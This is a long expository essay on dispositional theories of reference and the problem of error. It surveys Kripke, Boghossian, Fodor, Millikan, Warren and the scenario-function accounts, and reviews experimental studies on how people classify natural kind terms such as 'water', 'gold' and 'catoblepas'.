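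Boghossian was unconvinced by this in 1989. He argued that all dispositions show themselves only when nothing interferes, and that dying on the way to Alpha Centauri is interference. He also argued that we don't have to know everything that would be true of a traveller who survived. Physicists know how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with its pressure without knowing everything else that would be true if there were ideal gases. He admitted that some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it could if it were much bigger and faster. But he thought it was up to Kripke to show that the dispositionalist's idealisations are illegitimate in the same way.

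The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he was more sympathetic to the objection by 2015. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, because it could be there and still be the same kind of object. But a person who could add the largest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. We can't learn what her dispositions are from what she would say with such a brain, just as we can't learn them from the fact that she could then beat Magnus Carlsen at chess.

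This is a good reason to doubt that dispositions distinguish addition from every version of quaddition, but it matters much less for kind terms. A person with an ordinary brain could recognise a distant horse if she survived the trip to it. There may be an answer even for arithmetic. In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), Jared Warren points out that adding two huge numbers consists of many small steps. The woman would die before finishing, but for each pair of digits she is disposed to add them, write down the result and carry if necessary. Warren says she has a "composite" disposition to give whatever answer these steps would lead to. Guardo discusses Warren's paper at length and finds this proposal promising.

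### What I would say and what I ought to say

Kripke also objects that the woman's dispositions, even if they covered every case, would only determine what she *would* say, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she *ought* to say. If she is tired and says 115 instead of 125, she has failed to do what she meant to do, but no description of her tendencies seems to imply that she has failed at anything.

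The objection from what we ought to say is more serious in some senses of "ought" than in others. Some philosophers believe that a word's meaning puts its users under obligations whatever they want. A disposition plainly doesn't do that, but many other philosophers deny that meaning does either. In a weaker sense, the objection is only that words have conditions of correct use. If "horse" refers to horses, then it is incorrect to call a cow "horse", and someone who wants to speak the truth ought not to do it. A dispositional account that got the extension of "horse" right would imply this too. The weaker sense is the only one that nearly everyone in the debate accepts. If it is the right one, the objection adds little to the problem of error, and whether the account succeeds depends on its choice of C.

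### Ideal conditions

Perhaps only Neil's dispositions in ideal conditions count, when he is close to the animal, in good light, sober and awake. In those conditions he wouldn't call the cow "horse", so the cow is not in the term's extension and what he says at night is false.

This gives the right answer about the cow, but only because somebody who knows what "horse" refers to has chosen the conditions. Good light is not ideal for every word, since the best time to apply "star" is a dark night. If one has to know what a word refers to before one can say which conditions are ideal for it, the account is circular. Kripke made a similar complaint about arithmetic. Perhaps the woman would give the sum if she had a better brain, but this assumes that she meant addition, because if she meant quaddition she would give the quaddition instead.

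Boghossian argues that ideal conditions cannot be specified without circularity, because what people judge when they look at something depends on what else they believe. Neil might look at a currawong, an Australian bird, in perfect light and judge that it is a magpie because he has a wrong idea of what magpies look like, or thinks there are only magpies around. He might also judge a cow at noon to be a horse if a farmer he trusts has told him that a new breed of horse looks like that. Endlessly many beliefs could mislead him, and ideal conditions have to exclude them all. To say which beliefs these are, one has to say what they are about. But a theory that could do that without mentioning meaning would already have explained how thoughts can be about things, and wouldn't need ideal conditions.

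The dispositionalist may not have to exclude misleading beliefs one by one. A single condition might exclude them all without describing any of them, just as being a newborn baby excludes having any opinion about the Pope. But a creature with no background beliefs probably couldn't recognise horses either, so a condition this crude won't work for "horse". This is a weaker result than Boghossian wants, because it doesn't show that every such condition must fail.

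Some mistakes would also persist under ideal conditions. In 1750, Oscar could have looked at XYZ in the best light for as long as he liked and still called it "water". *Causal theories of reference* mentions that people reported seeing witches many times, although there weren't any. Presumably some of those people had a clear view of what they called a witch.

### The learning period

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), proposed that what a person's word refers to depends on how they learned it. While Neil was learning "horse", his parents showed him horses, encouraged him when he got it right and corrected him when he called a donkey "horse". By the end of the lessons, his use of the word was reliably connected with horses. That connection fixed what the word refers to, and after that he could misapply it. The lessons included no cows on dark nights, so he is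 making a mistake when he calls the cow he sees years later a "horse".

Fodor raised two objections to this. First, there is no clear moment at which people stop learning a word and start merely using it. Second, and more seriously, if Neil's parents had shown him a horsey-looking cow on a dark night during the lessons, he would have called it "horse". So even then he was disposed to apply the word to cows in the dark as well as to horses, and it was just luck that he met only horses.

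Dretske could say that Neil's parents would have corrected him, and they might have if they had known that the animal was a cow. But then Neil's word "horse" excludes cows because his parents already use it for horses and are trying to get him to do the same. Neil himself needs no intention to refer to horses, but the account now relies on what his parents mean. A learner without teachers might discover his mistake in another way, for instance by trying to saddle a cow, but he might never try this in the dark.

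### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer appeared in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and he refined it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts. It doesn't restrict the conditions at all. Fodor admits that both horses and cows in the dark cause Neil to say "horse", and compares the two connections:

1. If horses didn't cause Neil to say "horse", then cows on dark nights wouldn't either.
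2. If cows on dark nights didn't cause him to say "horse", horses still would.

The connection between the word "horse" and cows depends on the word's connection with horses, but not the other way round. The word refers to the things whose connection with it doesn't depend in this way on its connection with other things. This seems to describe what a mistake is. If Neil had learned to call horses "dobbin", he would have called the cow "dobbin" too. If he had better night vision, he would stop calling cows "horse" but still use the word for horses.

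An obvious explanation of the dependence is that Neil calls the cow "horse" because he takes it for a horse. But taking it for a horse involves having a thought about horses, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Fodor can reply that the theory requires only that the dependence hold, whatever explains it.

But it doesn't obviously hold. If all horses changed their appearance overnight so that Neil no longer recognised them, they would no longer cause him to say "horse", but the cow in the field, which looks the way horses used to look, still would. Statement 1 would then be false. If Neil instead stopped responding to the look of a horse, both connections would break, but this suggests that both depend on a connection between the word and a certain look. "Horse" would then refer to anything with that look, including the cow. Fodor's best reply is that people recognise horses in many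 ways, including by their hoofbeats and smell as well as their looks, so no single appearance is essential.

The difficulty about looks is an instance of the distality problem, the problem of explaining why a word refers to things in the world and not to something closer to the speaker, such as the pattern of light at his eyes. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober discuss causal theories stated purely in terms of probabilities, and they use "the hard problem" for the task of solving this problem and the disjunction problem together. Boghossian holds that asymmetric dependence runs into the same difficulties as ideal conditions. The farmer's story about the new breed shows why one might think so, since an asymmetric dependence theory also has to account for why all the connections that run through false beliefs are the dependent ones.

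### Function fixed by selection

A heart that has stopped pumping blood still has the function of pumping it, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, and that is why there are hearts today. Nobody had to intend hearts to do anything. Function in this sense provides a standard that a particular heart can fail to meet, and solving the problem of error requires such a standard.

The simplest way to use this idea is to let C be the conditions in which Neil's senses and brain are working as they evolved to work. These conditions don't exclude the case of the cow, because there is nothing wrong with Neil's eyes on a dark night. Human eyes have never been good at telling large animals apart in the dark.

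Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks instead at what creatures do in response to a sign. A honeybee's dance stands for the place where there is nectar, because the dance has survived by leading other bees to nectar. It stands for that place even when a bee gets it wrong. Natural selection did not produce words in the same way, but people keep using them because they are useful to speakers and hearers. When Neil says "horse", his friends fetch a saddle or make the owner an offer. These responses have usually succeeded when there was a horse and failed when there was a cow. The word has stayed in use because of its connection with horses, so Neil is wrong to call the cow a horse, however often he would do so.

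The main objection is that the history of a sign rarely singles out one kind. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies, and frogs that did this got fed. This history seems to fit the claim that the tongue is for catching flies, but also the claims that it is for catching food or small dark moving things. Similarly, saddling a mule works quite well, which might suggest that "horse" refers to anything one can ride. Millikan can draw on a more varied history in the case of words, because people do many things in response to "horse", and some of them, such as breeding horses, don't work with mules. It is much less clear that any past success distinguishes elms from a tree that looks like an elm and burns equally well.

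It also follows that dispositions no longer fix reference by themselves. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact duplicate of Neil, the duplicate would be disposed to call the same things "horse", but its word would refer to nothing because it would have no history. Some philosophers find this absurd, while others think it seems odd only because the case itself is odd.

David Lewis thought that what a word refers to depends partly on the world, because some classes of things are more natural than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that quaddition is a less eligible meaning than addition because it is "worse by a disjunction". The class of horses together with cows in the dark is likewise less eligible than the class of horses. If a word refers to the most natural class that fits its use reasonably well, then "horse" refers to horses,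 and Neil's occasional use of it for a cow is an acceptable misfit. One complaint is that this proposal seems to leave no room for the speaker's own contribution. That is perhaps less worrying for "horse" than for "weed" or "pet", which don't stand for natural classes.

### Horwich's basic acceptance dispositions

Paul Horwich, in *Meaning* (1998), notes that some of our dispositions explain others. People accept many kinds of sentences containing "and", mostly because they are disposed to accept "p and q" when they accept both "p" and "q", and vice versa. For "red", the basic disposition is to accept "That is red" when looking at something clearly red. Horwich holds that a word has its meaning because of the basic disposition that, together with other factors, explains how people use it.

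Some tendency involving clear views of horses, together with what other people have taught him, presumably explains Neil's overall use of "horse". The same tendency, combined with poor light, explains his remark about the cow, so there is no need to posit a separate basic tendency to accept "That is a horse" in front of cows.

But a basic disposition might be a response to the way horses look, and then it doesn't obviously pick out horses. Horwich denies that it has to. He thinks it is a mistake to demand that we be able to read a word's extension off the facts that give the word its meaning. On his view, once "horse" means what it does, it is trivial that the word is true of horses and nothing else, and there is no deeper relation of reference to explain. This avoids the disjunction problem by rejecting the formula. Anyone who wanted to know why Neil's dispositions connect him with horses,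 and not with everything that looks like one, will feel that Horwich has declined to answer. His use of "accept" also raises a question, because it sounds like a word for believing. Horwich thinks we can define acceptance by its role in producing behaviour and further acceptances, without saying what anyone accepts.

### Warren's defence

Warren returns to something close to the original formula, but adds three conditions on the dispositions that count, which Guardo summarises. A disposition is *general* if the person behaves that way in the overwhelming majority of a class of situations. An answer is *stable* if repeated checking tends to produce the same answer. Conditions are *normal* if nothing inside or outside the person interferes with how his mind works, as drink or exhaustion would. On this account, "plus" refers to addition because people have a general disposition to give the sum,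 stably, in normal conditions. A person who forgets to carry during a long addition has made a mistake, because in normal conditions he would nearly always carry.

Whether general dispositions can explain why Neil is wrong to call the cow "horse" depends on how one groups the situations. Neil usually meets cows in daylight, so he has a general disposition not to call them "horse". But if one considers only dark nights, he has a general disposition to call cows "horse". Appealing to what he would say after checking has the same weakness, since he will say "horse" every time he looks again from the gate, but not if he walks across the field. It is also unclear whether darkness makes conditions abnormal in Warren's sense, since it interferes with what Neil can see and not with how his mind works.

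Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, assumes that a dark and foggy night is not normal. He objects that Warren must then say that what a speaker means in the dark is whatever he would mean in normal conditions, which makes the account as circular as an appeal to ideal conditions. This objection seems too quick, because the reference of Neil's word "horse" isn't fixed again each night. If his dispositions by day fix what it refers to, the word can keep that reference overnight.

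Berg's other cases are harder for Warren. In one, a man who, like Putnam, can't tell elms from beeches calls both of them "elm", even when he is sober and in broad daylight. Since his disposition is general and stable and the conditions are normal, Warren's account implies that his word refers to both trees. Yet he may firmly believe that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. In another case, a man uses "elm" and "beech" for both trees without any pattern. He has no general disposition, so Warren's account implies that his words refer to nothing, which also seems wrong.

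Warren admits that some errors may occur even in normal conditions. Berg asks what would make them errors. If the dispositions a speaker has in normal conditions determine what he means, there is no further standard by which his answers could be wrong. Warren could say that only the overwhelming majority of a person's answers matter and that the exceptions are errors. That would account for an occasional slip, but not for the man who always calls beeches "elm".

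Suppose Warren has found a set of dispositions that gives every word the right extension. Guardo asks why those dispositions should fix reference, rather than the ones people have when they are drunk. It is not enough to answer that people get things right when they are sober. Neuroscientists can use evidence from brain damage and brain scans to support the claim that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex, but Guardo thinks dispositionalists have no similar evidence for their claim. In response to the sceptic's argument, *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* gives up standards of correctness altogether and explains meaning by agreement in dispositions. On this view, Neil and his neighbours can communicate perfectly well about the "horse" in the dark field, but there is no fact that they are all wrong about it.

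### Meaning under another name

None of these repairs requires Neil to intend that "horse" refer to horses, but they differ in whether they presuppose that some word or thought is already about horses. The appeal to ideal conditions does, unless someone can say what makes the conditions ideal without mentioning what the word refers to. Dretske's learning period does too, whenever the lessons rely on a teacher who already knows what the word means. Asymmetric dependence doesn't mention meaning, but the most natural reason to believe the dependence holds is that Neil has mistaken a cow for a horse.

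Selection is the clearest case of a standard that comes from neither intentions nor meaning. Warren could also begin to answer Guardo by appealing to it, because the dispositions people have when they are sober are largely the ones that made the word worth keeping. He already appeals to the circumstances in which our minds evolved when he explains what counts as interference. But if this is what makes his conditions the right ones, reference depends heavily on the history of the word or of the mind, and less on present dispositions. Horwich's account also does without intentions, but only because it doesn't try to explain how a disposition connects a word to horses.

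The man who calls beeches "elm" remains a problem for any account based on what he is now disposed to call things. His eyes and mind are working properly, and the light is good. One could say that he would correct himself if he learned more about trees, or that he is disposed to accept correction from people who know them. Berg replies that a disposition to follow other people takes the standard of correctness from outside the speaker, and that one must still explain where those people got it.

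## Dispositions to revise a classification after learning more

The man who calls beeches "elm" would probably stop if he learned more about trees, and he would say he had been wrong to call them that. According to a refined dispositional account, this is why the word "elm" never applied to beeches, even when he used it. The account holds that what a speaker's word refers to depends on what he would apply it to if he knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully. His first reactions count only if he would still agree with them under those conditions.

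In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, Cohnitz and Haukioja describe three reasons people correct how they classify things. Someone may discover something about the things themselves, learn how experts use the word, or think again. Thinking again matters even for "bachelor", which doesn't depend on experts or hidden structure. Suppose two women each call a few married men bachelors. One would take it back as soon as somebody questioned it, while the other would insist that the men are bachelors even though they have wives. Cohnitz and Haukioja conclude that only the second woman uses the word with a non-standard meaning.

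The account gives the right answer about Neil, who calls a cow "horse" on a dark night, because he would take this back if he knew more about the animal. It doesn't need to specify which conditions are good for recognising horses. It also answers Boghossian's point that endlessly many beliefs could mislead Neil even in good light. A farmer might mislead Neil by lying to him about a new breed of horse, for example, but Neil would know about the lie if he knew all the facts.

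Michael Johnson and Jennifer Nado, whose similar view Cohnitz and Haukioja discuss, hold that a word means what it does because of what the speaker would apply it to if she had all the relevant information. A fact is relevant if learning it would influence what she is disposed to apply the word to. This idealisation is more modest than requiring her to know every fact, which nobody could, but it counts some facts as relevant that have nothing to do with what the word refers to. Learning that a beech had just crushed her house, for example, might upset a botanist so much that she misidentified the next few trees. Johnson and Nado could require that the speaker reason properly from what she learns, but they would then have to say what proper reasoning is without mentioning what her words refer to.

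### A function from discoveries to extensions

Frank Jackson and David Chalmers developed a more exact version of this idea, which Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, adopt. A scenario is a complete description of a way the world might turn out to be. For a given speaker and a term T, let *f(w)* be the set of things in scenario *w* to which she would apply T, on reflection, if she accepted *w* as true. If @ is the scenario that describes the world as it really is, then

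*the extension of T for this speaker = f(@).*

The function *f* depends on the speaker, but @ depends on the world. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same function for "water" in 1750. Their surroundings differed, so the function gave H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his counterpart, although neither could have said which scenario was true. The same reasoning applies to Burge's arthritis patient. He and his counterpart are both disposed to accept correction from doctors, but their doctors use "arthritis" differently, so the word can have different extensions for them even though their dispositions are exactly alike. Burge's case therefore doesn't refute this view, though it does refute the simpler view that a word applies to whatever the speaker is disposed to call by it.

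Most people's function for "water" probably gives something like this:

| What people discover about the samples they have been calling "water" | What the speaker would then apply "water" to |
|---|---|
| Nearly all of them are H2O | H2O, but not other liquids that look like it |
| About half are H2O and half are XYZ | H2O and XYZ, but not a third liquid that looks like them |
| They have no composition in common | Any liquid that looks and behaves enough like them |

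Speakers' response to the second discovery is the hardest to predict. Some might decide that there are two kinds of water, as people did with jade when chemists found that it was two different minerals. Others might keep the word for whichever liquid they encountered first. The proportion of each substance probably matters too. Cohnitz and Haukioja imagine that 0.1 per cent of the metal people call gold turns out to have a different atomic number from the rest. They think people would stop calling that 0.1 per cent gold, and start applying the word to a greenish metal with the same atomic number as the rest.

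In all three cases the speaker takes the discovery to be about her own world. She may also judge what would count as water elsewhere. If our lakes hold H2O, she may say that a planet with only XYZ has no water. If our lakes turned out to hold XYZ, she would say that water is XYZ. Representing both sorts of judgement requires a function *F(w, u)*, which gives the things in a possible situation *u* that she would call "water" if *w* were true of the actual world. The simpler function *f(w)* is the special case in which *u* is the world that *w* describes.

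The account would be circular if scenarios could contain the word "water", since one of the facts in @ would then be that lakes contain water. A scenario therefore has to describe everything in other words, such as "hydrogen" and "liquid", and the speaker has to understand them. The account explains the reference of one word only by relying on the reference of others, so it can't explain the reference of every word at once.

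Putnam later argued that even a complete theory of the world would have infinitely many interpretations on which it was true. Lewis answered by appealing to natural classes, whose naturalness is a fact about the world and not one more sentence in the theory. Cohnitz and Haukioja reject this answer because it means that speakers don't determine what their words refer to. They therefore need another way to connect a basic vocabulary with the world. Dispositions to respond to things one can see and touch are an obvious candidate, but then the problem of error returns for that vocabulary.

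### What makes "water" depend on chemistry

Suppose scientists found that every bachelor in a large sample had a certain neural structure that nobody outside the sample had. Cohnitz and Haukioja think that people would ignore the discovery and go on classifying bachelors by age, sex and marital status. But people are disposed to change what they call "gold" when they learn about atomic numbers. According to them, this difference in dispositions makes the reference of "gold", but not of "bachelor", depend on hidden structure.

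They call this view meta-internalism. It says that a speaker's psychological states at the time of an utterance determine *how* her word refers, which means whether outside facts matter to its reference and, if so, which ones. This is compatible with externalism, because outside facts may still determine *what* the word refers to. Meta-externalism, which includes Lewis's view, denies that the speaker's psychological states determine how a word refers.

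Putnam imagines discovering that pencils are organisms, with nerves and offspring, and that there have never been any other pencils. The question is whether "pencil" would then refer to a species or to anything one can write with in a certain way. Putnam thought it would refer to whatever has the same nature as normal local pencils, because that is what we intend. Cohnitz and Haukioja ask whether he has described our intentions correctly. On their view, if people would go on using the word for anything that writes like a pencil even after this discovery, then it was never a word for a species.

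In *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, Cohnitz and Haukioja argue for meta-internalism on the grounds that reference should help to explain how people communicate. They imagine people who all use a name for whoever fits their description of its bearer. These people use "Gödel" for whoever proved incompleteness, understand each other that way, and say that the name would refer to Schmidt if Schmidt had done the proof. Suppose some outside fact nevertheless made the causal theory true of their names. If Schmidt did the proof, they would be successfully sharing information about Schmidt by uttering false sentences about Gödel, and the supposed reference of their names would explain nothing that they did.

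This is a good argument against the view that reference can diverge from the dispositions of an entire community. It is a weaker argument that each speaker's own dispositions determine what her words refer to. If one person would classify pencils differently from everyone around her, their usage might still explain most of what happens when she asks for a pencil. Cohnitz and Haukioja reply that if outside facts can fail to affect one speaker's behaviour, they can fail to affect two speakers' behaviour, and eventually everyone's. But if reference depends on what most speakers are disposed to do, it can't be independent of every speaker's dispositions.

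Meta-internalism doesn't require speakers to have an explicit intention that chemistry should determine what a word applies to. Cohnitz and Haukioja also deny that a speaker needs a particular kind of mechanism in her head. If Martians had our dispositions to use names but different brains, the same theory of reference would be true of their names. In their later paper, Cohnitz and Haukioja prefer to define the view by dispositions alone. If the content of an intention to use "water" for water already depends on the speaker's surroundings, they say, the distinction between meta-internalism and meta-externalism collapses.

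### Are these dispositions a kind of intention?

Kipper and Soysal think that the refined account leads back to the description theory. They argue from two principles:

1. If a speaker intends a word to refer to all and only the things with a certain property, then it refers to those things because she intends this.
2. If a relation to things outside the speaker explains why her word refers to them, then she intends it to refer to whatever stands in that relation.

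Kripke's examples of "Neptune" and "Jack the Ripper" support the first principle, and the second resembles his condition that a learner must intend to keep a name's reference. Suppose that "Gödel" refers to Gödel because he is at the origin of the causal chain that leads to a speaker's use of the name. The second principle implies that she intends the name to refer to whoever is at the origin of that chain, and the first implies that this intention explains why it refers to him. But then she is referring to him by a description, "the person at the origin of this chain". The same argument applies to "elm" if experts determine its reference.

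The natural response is to reject the second principle and hold that causal chains and experts fix reference by default, and that a speaker's intentions matter only when they conflict with this. Kipper and Soysal reply by defining intentions as dispositions. On their definition, a speaker intends "elm" to refer to all and only the things with property F if and only if she is disposed to adjust her confidence in what she says with "elm" to any information she has about the things with F. In their example, Ella becomes nearly certain that the person at the origin of her use of "Gödel" won the Einstein award in 1951, but her confidence that Gödel won it stays at 0.1, although she is perfectly rational. They conclude that the causal chain can't explain her reference. They think nobody can be neutral about whether the chain matters, since a speaker who learns something either adjusts her confidence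 or doesn't.

On this definition, a man who has never thought about causal chains or experts can still intend his words to depend on them, which makes the conclusion much less surprising than it sounds. Kipper and Soysal allow F to be a very unnatural property, and they identify it by asking what the speaker would judge her word to apply to in every scenario. We can derive such a property from any competent speaker's judgements, but a property derived this way doesn't explain why she makes them. Her dispositions to make those judgements would fix reference just as well if nobody called them an intention or a description.

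A disposition to revise what one calls "elm" doesn't require a prior thought about elms, so it avoids the regress that arises for ordinary intentions. But the definition mentions information about the things with F, so it presupposes that the speaker can already think about something. It has the same limitation as the account in terms of scenarios.

### Gold, metal and yellow stuff

Suppose someone points at a lump of gold and introduces the word "gold" for what she sees. The lump is also metal and yellow. Why does her word refer to gold and not to metals, or to everything yellow? Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because she seems to need to name the stuff *as* gold. In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki consider it the strongest objection to the view that pointing and causal chains fix reference without any description.

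Iikawa and Sasaki discuss two replies. The first is that natural kinds form a single hierarchy, so someone who names tigers only has to intend the right level, above Sumatran tigers but below the genus *Panthera*. They object that science recognises kinds that don't fit into one hierarchy, such as Newtonian fluids, which belong to both physics and chemistry. The reply also relies on an intention about the level. The second reply is that a word can refer partially to several things. Hartry Field held that Newton's "mass" partially refers to two quantities that relativity distinguishes. But if sixteenth-century speakers' "water" likewise partially referred to both H2O and XYZ, we would have to give up Putnam's judgement that it referred only to H2O.

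Dispositions to revise a classification fix reference better, at least in simple cases. Suppose Lena has learned "gold" from a few rings and coins. She doesn't call a silver spoon "gold", and nothing she could learn about it would change her mind, so her word doesn't refer to all metals. She calls a brass button "gold" but would take this back on learning that it is made of copper and zinc, so her word doesn't refer to everything yellow and shiny. If she would also accept a greenish metal after learning that it has gold's atomic number, her word refers to gold, even if she didn't think of gold as a kind when she learned the word.

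Jessica Brown proposed a related solution in *Natural Kind Terms and Recognitional Capacities* (1998), for communities that name a kind before they have any scientific account of it. Such people may be able to recognise gold by its look and feel without knowing what gold is. This can be a capacity to recognise gold rather than metal in general, because they respond to gold but not to iron or tin. The solution suits substances and animals that ordinary people can pick out in their own surroundings. It doesn't help the man who can't tell an elm from a beech, because he has no such capacity for either.

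It is less clear that Lena needs no intention at all. When she learns that the button is brass, she gives more weight to what it is made of than to its colour. She may implicitly intend "gold" to stand for a kind of stuff. But she might just have a general tendency to expect that things of one kind share something deeper than their looks, and to give up a classification when they turn out not to. Because that tendency would apply to any word for a substance, it could help to fix the reference of "gold" without presupposing a thought about gold. It would be wrong to call this tendency an intention merely because it gives the same result as one.

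People who know no chemistry are a harder case. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' day could have distinguished from gold but that a modern laboratory easily could. He holds that the ancient Greek word for gold did not apply to it. On the refined account, whether it applied depends on what Archimedes would have said if he had known modern chemistry. But he would have needed years of instruction to understand the evidence, and that might have changed his dispositions as well as informed him. Cohnitz and Haukioja distinguish revising a classification from changing a word's meaning by whether the speaker regards his earlier uses as mistakes. Archimedes would be revising his classification if he said "I was wrong to call that gold", but changing the word's meaning if he said only "From now on I won't call that gold". They admit that the two are hard to tell apart in experiments.

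People used to call whales fish, and most would now say that this was a mistake. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, report John Dupré's argument that people changed their usage because they misread the science, since "fish" isn't really a scientific term. If he is right, people who learned still more might go back to calling whales fish. What someone would say after one biology lesson is therefore poor evidence of what she would say if she knew everything relevant.

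### When revisions don't agree

The refined account assumes that there is only one verdict the speaker would finally reach on each case. An example from Mark Wilson, which Iikawa and Sasaki retell, suggests that there may be more than one. A group he calls druids have lived for centuries on a remote island and speak a language like old English. When an aeroplane flies over, they call it a "bird". If they had first found the same plane crashed in the jungle, they would have called it a "house".

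Suppose the druids would stick to whichever answer they gave first, however much they later learned about aeroplanes. Then they could end up with the same information and still disagree because they received it in a different order. The function *f* would no longer give a single answer for each scenario. One could add the order of learning to the function, but nothing makes any one order correct.

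A more cautious rule is that "bird" applies to the things the druids would call "bird" whatever order they learned the facts in, and doesn't apply to the things they would not call "bird" whatever the order. For everything else, it is indeterminate whether the word applies. On this rule, sparrows are birds, stones aren't, and there was no fact about whether aeroplanes were birds before one turned up. This seems right to Wilson, and it seems right in general when nothing about the speakers favours either answer. But it counts against Kipper and Soysal's claim that nobody can be neutral. Whether the druids would change how they use "bird" in response to information about flying machines depends on when they happen to learn it, so there may be no single property they intend the word to pick out.

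Iikawa and Sasaki instead propose temporal externalist descriptivism, on which relevant later theorists determine what earlier speakers referred to. Reference then depends on what people actually go on to discover and decide, not just on what the earlier speakers would have said. This makes reference more determinate, but in a case like the druids', accident would settle it. If a storm had brought the plane down before anyone saw it, the word "bird" as the druids' ancestors used it would have had a different extension.

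Some speakers might never settle on a classification. A woman might stop calling a genetically altered fish a "salmon" whenever she thought about its genes, and start again whenever she thought about buying one. If she would keep switching however long she reflected, she has no final verdict. That is tolerable if it happens only with unusual fish, but if it also happened with ordinary salmon, the account would imply that her word had almost no extension.

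Revisions can also conflict between speakers, but this is less serious than it looks. If two people disagree about what they would call "water" if the lakes had contained two substances, they have different functions. But the lakes contain mostly one substance, and both functions may give the same extension for the actual world. The two people would still disagree about some imaginary cases, and perhaps about what could have been water.

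A speaker's function may also change. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann gave people versions of Twin Earth in which speakers constantly misapply a word like "water" or "salt" to another kind. In two experiments, participants' judgements indicated that the word eventually switches to the new kind. If so, what a speaker would say after thirty years on Twin Earth isn't a good guide to what her word referred to when she arrived. This is compatible with meta-internalism, which ties the reference of an utterance to the speaker's dispositions at the time. But it makes it important to ask what a speaker would say if she learned the facts now, before she forms a new habit.

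### How people classify in experiments

Dispositions are facts about people, so experiments can test whether ordinary speakers have the ones that Putnam and Kripke assumed. Early results were mixed. Devitt and Porter describe two experiments by Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) with "cat" and other familiar words. The causal theory correctly predicted only 58 per cent of the answers in one and 76 per cent in the other. A significant number of participants gave the same verdict on two incompatible sentences, one saying that Tibby is a cat but not a mammal, and the other that she is not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars.

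Genone and Lombrozo (2012) used stories like Burge's about "arthritis", but with an invented disease, "tyleritis", and asked whether two speakers were using the word for the same thing. Most participants took account of both the descriptions the speakers associated with the word and the causal source of their use of it. Genone and Lombrozo concluded that both factors help determine the reference of a single meaning, a view called the hybrid theory. In *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon instead defend an ambiguity theory, on which a kind term has a causal reading in some conversational settings and a descriptive one in others.

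A third group of studies let people give both answers. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), report four experiments on cases like Twin Earth. People tended to agree that there is a sense in which the liquid is water, and also that ultimately, given what it really means to be water, there is a sense in which it isn't truly water at all. Tobia and colleagues take this as evidence that people have two separate criteria for belonging to a kind, one based on superficial properties and the other on deeper causal ones. In a more realistic experiment, they asked about a fish that scientists had made by altering the genes of salmon. Participants were more inclined to count it as salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one.

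Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2021), ran three experiments on five familiar kind terms, including "water" and "tiger". They used both the usual story, in which a sample looks right but has the wrong structure, and the reverse, such as a planet where H2O takes the form of greenish lumps that stay solid up to about 800°C. Participants treated both appearance and underlying nature as important. Their judgements also varied in degree with how similar the new sample was to familiar ones. If these judgements would survive reflection, *f* should assign each thing a degree of membership rather than just a yes or no.

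The reversed story is hard to interpret. Devitt and Porter point out that whatever makes water what it is should also explain how it behaves. A participant who hears that some H2O is a green mineral may reasonably suspect that it differs from water in some deeper respect. If she refuses to call it "water" for that reason, her refusal is still based on hidden structure. They suggest telling a story about animals instead, since everyone knows that an unusual environment can change how an animal looks.

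Devitt and Porter tested use directly, and expected the results to support the causal theory. In their story, based on one by Nichols and colleagues, medieval biologists described "catoblepas" as bull-like animals with heavy heads, scales and poisonous breath. No such animals existed, but the descriptions came from sightings of wildebeests. If the descriptions fix the word's reference, there were never any catoblepas, but if its causal history does, catoblepas are wildebeests.

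They asked 80 people to write what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas, and discarded 27 answers that were unclear or irrelevant. Other groups judged one sentence as true or false, or chose between two. The results were as follows:

| What participants did | Answers counted | Catoblepas were real | Catoblepas did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote what textbooks should say | 53 | 30 | 23 |
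| Judged whether they were real animals, falsely described | 38 | 34 | 4 |
| Judged whether they "did not really exist" | 40 | 7 | 33 |
| Chose between the two claims | 40 | 22 | 16 |

The two remaining people in the last group chose both claims. When people wrote their own answers, the split was no different from chance. When they judged a single sentence, most agreed with it, whichever sentence it was, and the average confidence was above 8 out of 10 in both groups.

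Another 62 people judged both sentences, half of them in each order. Thirty-one contradicted themselves, nearly always by calling both sentences true. When the sentence denying that catoblepas existed came first, 24 of 31 people accepted it, compared with 15 of 31 when it came second. Nineteen people in the first group contradicted themselves, as did 12 in the second. Their explanations gave no sign that they had noticed two meanings of the word. One wrote that the animals were real but that the name stood for something that never existed.

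These answers would be a serious problem for the refined account if they showed what people would say on reflection. But Devitt and Porter doubt that their own test was a good one. The participants first saw "catoblepas" in the story, so they had no established use of it and had to guess what the experimenters meant. The same is true of "tyleritis" and most of the other invented words. Familiar words create a different difficulty. Cohnitz and Haukioja describe a pilot study in which people heard that scientists had found the liquid in lakes to be XYZ and not H2O, and many of them decided that the scientists must have lost their minds.

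In 2009 Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja tested whether people revise their classifications. Using only invented kinds, they told participants about new samples that looked like the known samples of a kind, and said either that the two had the same underlying nature or that they didn't. After the participants had classified the new samples, the experimenters told them that this information was wrong and that the opposite was true. Most participants changed their classification to fit, as people would if they classified by underlying nature. But a minority didn't, so the result was inconclusive. When the experimenters offered the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", only 17 per cent chose it, which counts against the idea that people are aware of two meanings.

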